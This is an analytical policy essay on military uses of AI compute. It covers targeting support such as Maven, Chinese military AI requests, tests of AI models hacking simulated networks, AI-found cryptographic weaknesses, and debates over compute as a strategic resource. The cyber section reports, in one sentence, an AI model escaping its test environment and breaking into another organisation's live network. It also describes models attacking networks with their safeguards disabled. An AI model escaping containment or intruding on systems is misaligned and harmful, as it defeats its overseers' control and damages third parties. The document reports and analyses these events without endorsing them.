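These figures cover reading only. A model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it reads would need more than ten times as many chips. But a service does not have to run the largest model on everything. A detector that needs little compute can discard frames of empty fields and pass only the interesting ones to a better model.

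Ukraine's experience suggests that a military short of computing power has to ration its use of AI. VEZHA, the part of Delta that handles live drone video, uses AI to rank feeds by how much is happening in them, so that people watch the ones with fighting or troop movements. Reviewing recorded footage with AI takes considerable computing power, so the team does this only for the hardest material, such as blurred or high-altitude video, and leaves the clear footage to people.

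Using AI to process calls and messages can save a lot of labour. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, reads soldiers' group chats, and extracts names, places and equipment. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human work by an estimated 99 per cent. He sells the product, so the figure needs independent support, but language software does transcription and sorting well. The chips that run it can be in any data centre with a secure connection, far from the front.

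### Planning and command with language models

A decision-support system gathers information and proposes options to a commander. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Detection software marks possible targets in satellite and drone images with a yellow box. When a user selects a box, the software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

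Ranking a few dozen aircraft takes a trivial amount of computing. Language models need more. Palantir brought them to classified networks through a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2024. An officer can ask the model questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or request possible courses of action.

CSIS gives no figure for the computing behind this, but the number of users allows a rough estimate. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had passed 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. If each user ran a million tokens a day through a 70-billion-parameter model, the military would need about 400 H200s running at 40 per cent of peak performance. The real number would be higher, since chips generate text less efficiently than they process input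 and demand would surge in a crisis. AI agents, which work through many steps without supervision, could easily use ten times as many tokens. This suggests the military would need hundreds to several thousand chips, in data centres cleared for secret work.

Training the model takes far more, but commercial companies pay for that and would do it anyway.

CSIS cites reports that the American military used Anthropic's model, Claude, through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, and through another Palantir system in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Logistics staff also experimented with AI during the Iran war, when specialists built trial applications alongside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, according to Vincent's *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). By March 2026 every US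 combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A dispute that year showed that the work of switching models can hold up military AI, as a lack of chips can. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Replacing Claude took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the replacement was nearly complete. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had explained in the spring that fitting a new model into protected systems took a lot of work.

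It is much harder to establish how far such systems speed up a headquarters or reduce its staff. The best-known comparison predates Maven's language models. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters, had used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq War targeting cell. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

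Probasco watched one exercise and interviewed people who had developed and used the system, but she gives no measure of "performance" and no source for the comparison. The corps achieved its result in exercises, where mistakes do less harm than in war. Much of the saving came from giving soldiers direct access to satellite data and moving approvals through one program instead of by hand. Neither change takes many AI chips. The corps' often-repeated figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour was a goal.

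Claims from 2026 are larger but no better supported. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. CSIS does not explain the baseline, and the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how many targets planners had chosen beforehand. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

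The Pentagon's AI chief has made a more modest and more believable claim, that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff who no longer copy data between programs will certainly save time. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker 2026) describes a newer tool for which that speed is still a goal.

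Faster targeting is only an advantage if the targets are right. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate. Better figures may be slow to arrive. The Pentagon's AI office, which took charge of Maven in 2026, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to publish as much as it used to.

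Militaries can also use language models for war-gaming. The models play the commanders and political leaders on each side of an imagined crisis, and staff can run the same crisis hundreds of times to see how it might unfold. If ten players take 40 turns each, at 20,000 tokens per turn, a thousand games would take about 33 H200s one day, which is within reach of a university. It is harder to know whether the results mean anything. Repeating a game a thousand times gives a precise picture of how the model behaves, but a real opponent may behave quite differently, and more compute does not fix that.

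### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's purchasing notices give the fullest public picture of its plans in this area. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keywords and a language model, translated them with the same model, and then read a large share themselves, checking the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

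The requests cover every domain of warfare. Most targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking objects by combining radar, satellite images and video. A notable number of requests concern the sea, including software to detect submarines in sonar recordings. The authors see these as an effort to offset American naval strength. Predicting underwater conditions takes so much data that some units also asked for storage and computing power. Other requests sought ways to calculate a satellite's orbit, translate Ukrainian documents, and produce fake video from a library of material in at least ten languages.

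Several requests concern command. One was for software to forecast the course of political events, and another was for a group of large models that would work together on video, images, speech and text. One system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was to support reinforcement learning with simulations, which can use a lot of compute. Probasco and colleagues suggest that decision-support software especially appeals to the PLA, which distrusts its own officers' judgement. A few notices also included requests for American chips or for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

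Such a request is the first step in a long process. A company has to bid, win the contract and build a working system. The armed forces then have to connect it to their sensors and networks, train people to use it and test whether it still works under jamming and deception. Any of these steps can fail. The Pentagon began working to link all its sensors and weapons in 2019, and in April 2025 government auditors found that it still had no framework to guide the effort.

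Many of the notices involve small sums, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which fits trials and prototypes better than equipment for a whole army. None was for a major weapons system. The total of 9,000 also calls for caution, because the authors count data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as "AI-related". They did not count requests by task or technique, so their remarks about which ones received the most emphasis are judgements. Outsiders cannot check the original notices, which are no longer online and which the authors chose not to cite individually.

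Probasco and colleagues say they do not know which projects succeeded, so the study could overstate the PLA's capabilities. It could also understate them, since the PLA's most advanced work is probably secret and would not appear in public notices. The study is good evidence of what Chinese officers want and how widely they are experimenting, but weak evidence of what they could use in a war.

### Compute needs by task

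Most of the sensor work on the PLA's list would run on modest hardware. The language systems would need data-centre chips, and how many would depend on how heavily the PLA used those systems. The table compares the main tasks. The language-model rows assume the 70-billion-parameter model. All H200 counts assume the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed, so the counts indicate only rough scale. "Exposure" means how far limits on data-centre chips could hold a military back.

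| Task | Compute to train | Compute to run | Type and place of chip | Exposure to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting targets and steering a drone | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP; one GPU for minutes to days | Up to about 5 trillion operations per second | Small board on the drone | Very low |
| Coordinating a drone swarm | Unknown; perhaps 10²³ FLOP if learned in simulation | Probably small | Data-centre GPUs for training, small boards in flight | Low to moderate, in training only |
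| Detecting objects in video and satellite images | As for a drone | About 13 H200s per 1,000 video feeds | GPUs at a command post or data centre | Low |
| Reading intercepts and describing video with a language model | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more, usually by a company | Tens to hundreds of H200s, and thousands with long reasoning | Data-centre GPUs | High for volume, low for a few copies |
| Decision support for 100,000 users | As above | Hundreds to thousands of H200s | GPUs in secure data centres | Moderate to high |
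| War-gaming with language models | As above | About 33 H200s for a day per 1,000 games | GPUs in any secure data centre | Low |

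## What does large-scale compute add to cyber operations and codebreaking?

Most claims about faster planning and targeting are based on exercises or officials' estimates. Hacking is easier to measure because evaluators can build a network, have a model attack it, and record whether the model gets in, how long it takes and what the computing costs.

Armed forces break into networks to steal information or to be able to disable something, such as a power supply, during a war. The attacker must find a way in, gain the permissions of a legitimate user or administrator, and move between machines until they reach the one they need. This can take skilled people days or weeks, and such people are always in short supply. An AI agent that can do the work alone lets a military use chips in place of some of them.

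### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a British government body that tests leading AI models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

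OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the earlier success rate. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, so Cooling Tower is the test closest to wartime sabotage.

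AISI had built a weak path into its earlier networks for the models to find. It left no such path in its hardest network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

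| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

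GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Switching off the safeguards is reasonable for judging military use, because a state that had trained or stolen a model would do the same. The setup error makes the perfect scores harder to interpret.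 Even without the error, twelve successes in twelve runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent.

### The cost of training and the cost of an attack

Training a model that can do this takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Once someone has trained it, each attack is cheap. AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of the hardware involved. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, $168 pays for 56 chip-hours. Spread over the median run, this comes to fewer than four chips:

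chips per attack = 168 ÷ 3 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 3.6

The true figure may well be lower, since the price of using a commercial model usually includes the developer's other costs and profit. A very large model may need more than four chips to hold its parameters, but one group of chips can serve many attacks at once. The 3.6 figure is each attack's average share of those chips.

On this estimate, a cluster of 10,000 H200s could run about 2,750 attacks at once, or 4,300 a day. In the nearly three weeks the same cluster would need to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, it could carry out about 79,000 attacks. The leading models almost certainly took far more compute to train, so the compute used to train one of them could run even more attacks.

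A military attacking a hundred networks at once would need only about 360 chips. Total compute therefore matters little for spying on a short list of important targets. It matters more for a campaign against thousands of networks, such as an attempt to disrupt a whole country's infrastructure at the start of a war. Even then, the attacker might run out of worthwhile targets before running out of chips, and defenders who notice a method on one network can block it on others.

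An attacker can also use more compute on each attempt. AISI's paper on The Last Ones test reported that models completed up to 59 per cent more steps with a limit of 100 million tokens than with 10 million. Extra compute therefore helped, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Better models improved the results more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. The median cost fell by 60 per cent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded the trend. The estimate allowed a fixed 2.5 million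 tokens per task, so the gain came from better models, not longer attempts.

An old model is therefore a bigger handicap than a small cluster for a military short of chips. Limits on chips could delay a country that has to train its own leading model, but they would do much less to restrict one that already had such a model and wanted to use it against a few hundred networks.

### Codebreaking

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Guessing keys is impractical even with enormous compute. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million H200s could each test one key with every arithmetic operation, far faster than any real chip could, they would still need about 11 billion years to try them all.

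Codebreakers therefore look for mathematical shortcuts, and AI models have started to find them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break many current methods. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

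Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

At the same $3 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about 550 H200s for the 60 hours. Almost any government could afford that, if it had the model. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no secrets. Even if HAWK had been in use, breaking a signature scheme would let an attacker forge messages or software updates, but would not by itself let them read encrypted messages. The $100,000 is also the price of a single success, from which we can't tell how many other schemes would withstand the same effort.

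The later discoveries concern encryption already in use, and much less about them is public. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers pointed out that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

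Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, gave a broader warning. It told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, NSA added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice.

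Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Both companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). These separate discoveries suggest that others with comparable models could make them too, so secrecy may not protect the affected systems for long.

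Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the US government had not named the affected methods by December 4, and the people who know the details have apparently promised secrecy. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, in remarks collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). These methods protect much of the world's internet traffic. Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that other experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

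The military stakes could be high even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. New encryption will not protect messages already recorded. Sabin notes that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life, which makes upgrades slow and expensive.

The role of compute depends on how much work it takes to break each key once the method is known, which neither company has disclosed. If it takes a lot, the number of chips limits how many messages an intelligence service can read. Otherwise, knowing the method matters more than having more chips. In both cases, finding the weakness required a leading model, which takes a large cluster to train.

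### From tests to real operations

Real networks have people and software watching for intruders, and AISI's simulated networks do not, so an attacker who spends 15 hours trying things may set off an alarm in a real network. Tests on real products suggest more modest abilities than Zero Energy does. The security company Irregular set models to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14 to 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Astra scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's grades are only a rough guide to difficulty.

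Models have nonetheless broken into real networks. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them, with the AI doing most of the work. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, in what is known as the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes both cases, along with reports from August that suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

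Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cyber services, uses these incidents to argue for more American spending on such services. But the incidents show that the absence of defenders in AISI's tests does not fully explain the models' success. They also show that state hackers still do some of the work themselves. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI in warning about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated methods with hands-on work.

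The 2025 campaign also complicates the case for export controls, because the attackers used an American company's model through its commercial service and needed no AI chips of their own. The company could see what they were doing and close their accounts, which it could not have done if they had been running a copy of the model on their own hardware.

Defenders can use the same models, with advantages such as being able to give a model full access to their own code and settings and to start before any attacker does. During a two-week trial, AISI staff used several leading models to find and fix several real mistakes in the setup of the institute's own cloud systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial of AI for defending government networks. But a defender has to install each fix on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still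 has the flaw. Military equipment can be especially slow to update. Defence also takes compute, so a shortage of chips in China would make Chinese networks harder to protect.

By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by the French technology site Clubic. The security company VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4 per cent. That share has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws would also have roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The count excludes flaws that a military has found and kept secret, which are the most useful ones in a war.

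Anyone with an open-weight or stolen model can use it without needing a cluster to train one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by summer 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that began with Mythos Preview. Even so, Johnson reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) that researchers were increasingly worried about models well below the frontier.

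Some of these models are also cheap to run. The Decoder reports that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, and a weak model can fail however often someone runs it. But if DeepSeek's open-weight model is good enough for a particular target, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Limits on chips can reduce the number of attempts, but people keep the models they have already downloaded. In 2026, US officials turned to licence letters for AI models as well.

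## Why is AI compute treated as a strategic resource?

A strategic resource is one whose supply can shift the balance of power between states. American officials began to see computing power this way around 2020. The idea came from a small group of researchers, several of whom joined the Biden White House in 2021 and helped design the chip controls. Officials of both parties have repeated it since, usually explaining how compute drives AI in much more detail than how AI would win a war.

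### From the AI triad to the AI Action Plan

Ben Buchanan, a member of that group, set out the idea in 2020 in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He wrote that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data", and he called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Data are the examples, an algorithm is the procedure for learning from them, and computing power carries out the procedure. His main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten thousand H200s could now repeat that training in less than a day.

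In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States significant leverage, while data and algorithms gave it little because China already did well in both. He thought policymakers were focusing on the wrong input, since they kept comparing data to oil and treated compute as "a boring commodity".

Treating compute as a strategic resource was partly a bet. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan recalled that in 2021 he believed compute would be central but could not prove it. He also said that the case for export controls never depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Officials had justified the controls with uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, which do not require AGI.

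On September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said its previous "sliding scale" approach of trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough. On a sliding scale, officials release older chips for export as better ones appear, but they have no reason to do so if they want the largest possible lead.

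Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" because progress in each helps many other fields, and he mentioned military modernisation as one result. He said little about what the chips would do in a war, but he cited the recent sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces over time. Buchanan, who wanted the most aggressive version of the policy, told ChinaTalk that the October 2022 controls stopped short of it because Sullivan had other interests to balance.

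Treating AI compute as a strategic resource became formal policy in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden wrote that current AI development "depends heavily on computational resources", and that to stay ahead the United States had to keep making the most sophisticated chips and building the most advanced data centres. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the China specialist Sam Bresnick noted that the memorandum names no military applications that the most advanced AI would make possible. Some may appear in its classified annex, which covers hostile uses of AI.

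The Trump administration discarded much of Biden's AI policy but kept its treatment of AI compute as a strategic resource. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) described advanced AI compute as a source of economic growth and "novel military capabilities", and therefore treated denying it to adversaries as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security (WorldECR, 2025). The plan also urged American companies to meet the rest of the world's demand for AI, so that allies would not turn to rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this active promotion of exports as the main break with Biden's approach.

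In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that the most advanced research depends on advanced chips. It reported that armed forces had already used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and it described weapons design, cyber operations and autonomous vehicles as potential uses. The agencies did not predict that a lead in compute would decide a war, and they judged in a later chapter that the fundamental principles of warfare had not changed.

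Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow who advocates tighter controls, went further in *AI and the American Dream*. He told a Senate committee in June that talent, capital, energy and data would all affect the contest with China, but that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". He was referring to the AI contest as a whole. He also described a new kind of "personalized warfare", citing Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, but he did not show that either depended on large amounts of compute.

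### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Chips suit export controls much better than data and algorithms, the other two parts of the triad. A person can carry a dataset across a border on a drive, or an algorithm in their head, and once either gets out, any number of people can use it at once. A data-centre chip is a physical object with a serial number. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, and time a chip spends on one job is unavailable for another. The Action Plan proposed features that would let officials check a chip's location, according to Defense One (2025).

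Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. A government that can influence these three companies has leverage over most of the world's supply. Nobody has comparable leverage over the text, images and mathematical ideas that AI also depends on.

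These reasons explain why compute is easy to control, but they don't show that it matters more than data or skill for a particular weapon. Gupta and Reddie object to treating compute as a measure of danger, though they accept that it is a practical bottleneck for research on the most advanced models. They argue that compute came to look decisive in large part because of research on scaling and the strong appeal to regulators of a single number that an inspector can check.

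People who call compute strategic often compare it to oil or enriched uranium. The table shows how far each comparison goes.

| | Oil | Highly enriched uranium | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Burning destroys it | A bomb destroys it | Chips last for years |
| Amount needed | Grows with the size of the operation | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | No fixed amount, and better methods reduce it |
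| Copying the result | Impossible | Impossible | Easy, once someone has trained a model |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Impossible | Easy, by renting |
| Civilian use | Enormous | Very small | Enormous |

Oil is the better comparison for running AI at scale. An army with more fuel can drive further, and an intelligence service with more chips can read more intercepted messages. But losing access to oil is more urgent than losing access to new chips. The United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil before cutting it off in 1941, and Japan had perhaps two years of reserves. Japanese leaders could calculate when their navy would run out of fuel, and they went to war before that date. A country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually, which puts less pressure on it but also gives it less reason for a desperate attack.

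AI chips are harder to monitor than enriched uranium, to which people who want to track chips often compare them. Enriched uranium is scarce, difficult to make and necessary for one kind of bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its rough benchmark for a single weapon, but no one can name the equivalent number of chips. Inspectors can also measure how close a uranium sample is to weapons grade, whereas a chip carries no record of what it has calculated. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States alone has more than five million AI chips, nearly all of them in commercial use.

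### The case for a decisive advantage

If compute only made armies somewhat more efficient, it would be one useful resource among many. The strongest forecast is that a country with a large enough lead in compute could gain a decisive advantage, so that rivals could no longer resist it at a cost they would accept. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the thinking among strategic planners as a belief that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". The forecast depends on four premises:

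- More compute produces more capable AI.
- General capability turns into military power.
- This happens faster than rivals can respond.
- The lead lasts long enough to use.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. But they are not really independent, because an AI system that could run a weapons research programme by itself would make every later claim more likely. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage therefore comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

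### Does capability rise with compute?

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured how well language models of many sizes predicted the next token of a text. They found that a model's error fell smoothly as training compute rose:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by a further 11 per cent. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but they are predictable, and companies were willing to spend billions of dollars on them. According to Pruet and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, developers have trained the largest current models with more than ten billion times the compute used for the largest models of 2010. In 2024 OpenAI also showed that models solve harder problems if they use more compute to reason before they answer.

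Nobody can reliably tell from an 11 per cent drop in prediction error which new skills a model will have. Some researchers reported "emergent abilities" absent in small models but present in large ones. Gupta and Reddie think these reports strongly influenced policy. If a dangerous ability might appear suddenly at some level of compute, officials have good reason to want to keep rivals below that level.

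Better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,250 in two years. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, two strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with the American export limits.

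CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* used a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to argue that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. However, most researchers do not train the largest models, so the survey is weak evidence about the few laboratories that do. Those laboratories also need compute to find better methods, since they test new ideas by training models. Feith lists the ability to run more experiments among the benefits of scale.

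The premise holds up well for general-purpose models. It is much weaker for the small, specialised ones that guide drones.

### From capability to military power

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the AI chips in the United States could write several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. They conceded that nobody had yet used output on this scale to change the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because people had not learned how to use them. Hacking has since become the clearest case of AI models' general ability turning directly into a military one, and it needed no new equipment, whereas a better missile still has to be manufactured.

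A modest lead in AI could suddenly produce a large advantage. One explanation is that planners can foresee only so many decisions ahead, and better AI could let one side see further than the other. Moving an army's supplies through a different port, for example, might look sensible for the next six decisions and go badly wrong on the seventh. A commander who can see seven decisions ahead can lure an opponent who sees only six into making that mistake.

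Planning further ahead takes a lot of compute. If every decision offers ten options, a computer that checks every possibility needs ten times the compute to look one decision further ahead. Good planning software ignores most bad options, and if only three are worth considering each time, the same increase lets it look about two decisions further. The software also has to predict what each decision will lead to. In chess, the rules determine this, but in a war it depends on weather, morale and an enemy who is trying to mislead you.

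Faster science could matter more than better planning. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, discusses this possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The paper, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, begins with the "wonder weapon", a sudden breakthrough that gives its owner a decisive first-mover advantage. Mitre and Predd treat this as a plausible risk that governments should plan for, but don't claim to know how likely it is.

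Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science down, because accurate predictions from a wrong theory might keep researchers attached to it. In February, Pruet and colleagues listed new attacks on encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence, and still called it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as surprising as the quantum algorithms for breaking codes. Claude's attack on HAWK five months later settles part of that question for mathematics, but much less of it for fields in which someone has to build and test a physical object.

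### Adoption

An armed force also has to change how it works before a new technology does it much good. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an organisation that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the most developed version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He found that the countries that gained most from such a technology were those that spread it widely, and often not those that led in inventing it. Germany dominated the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic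 power by using machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in electronics and memory chips, but American firms adopted computers more widely and Japan did not overtake the United States.

Ding attributes these results mostly to the number of ordinary engineers each country trained. A government that accepted his view would worry less about a few months' lead in the best model and more about whether thousands of officers and technicians could use a good one. But his evidence concerns economic growth over decades, while a war may last weeks. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because it arrives as software and can help install itself. Maven gained users quickly, but the number of users doesn't show how well they use it.

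Buchanan fears that America will repeat the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany used far better in 1940. The comparison is a good one because France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, many of them with thicker armour, but German crews had better radios and had trained to fight together with aircraft and infantry. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute "buys us time", and that the country would get "zero points" if it wasted that time.

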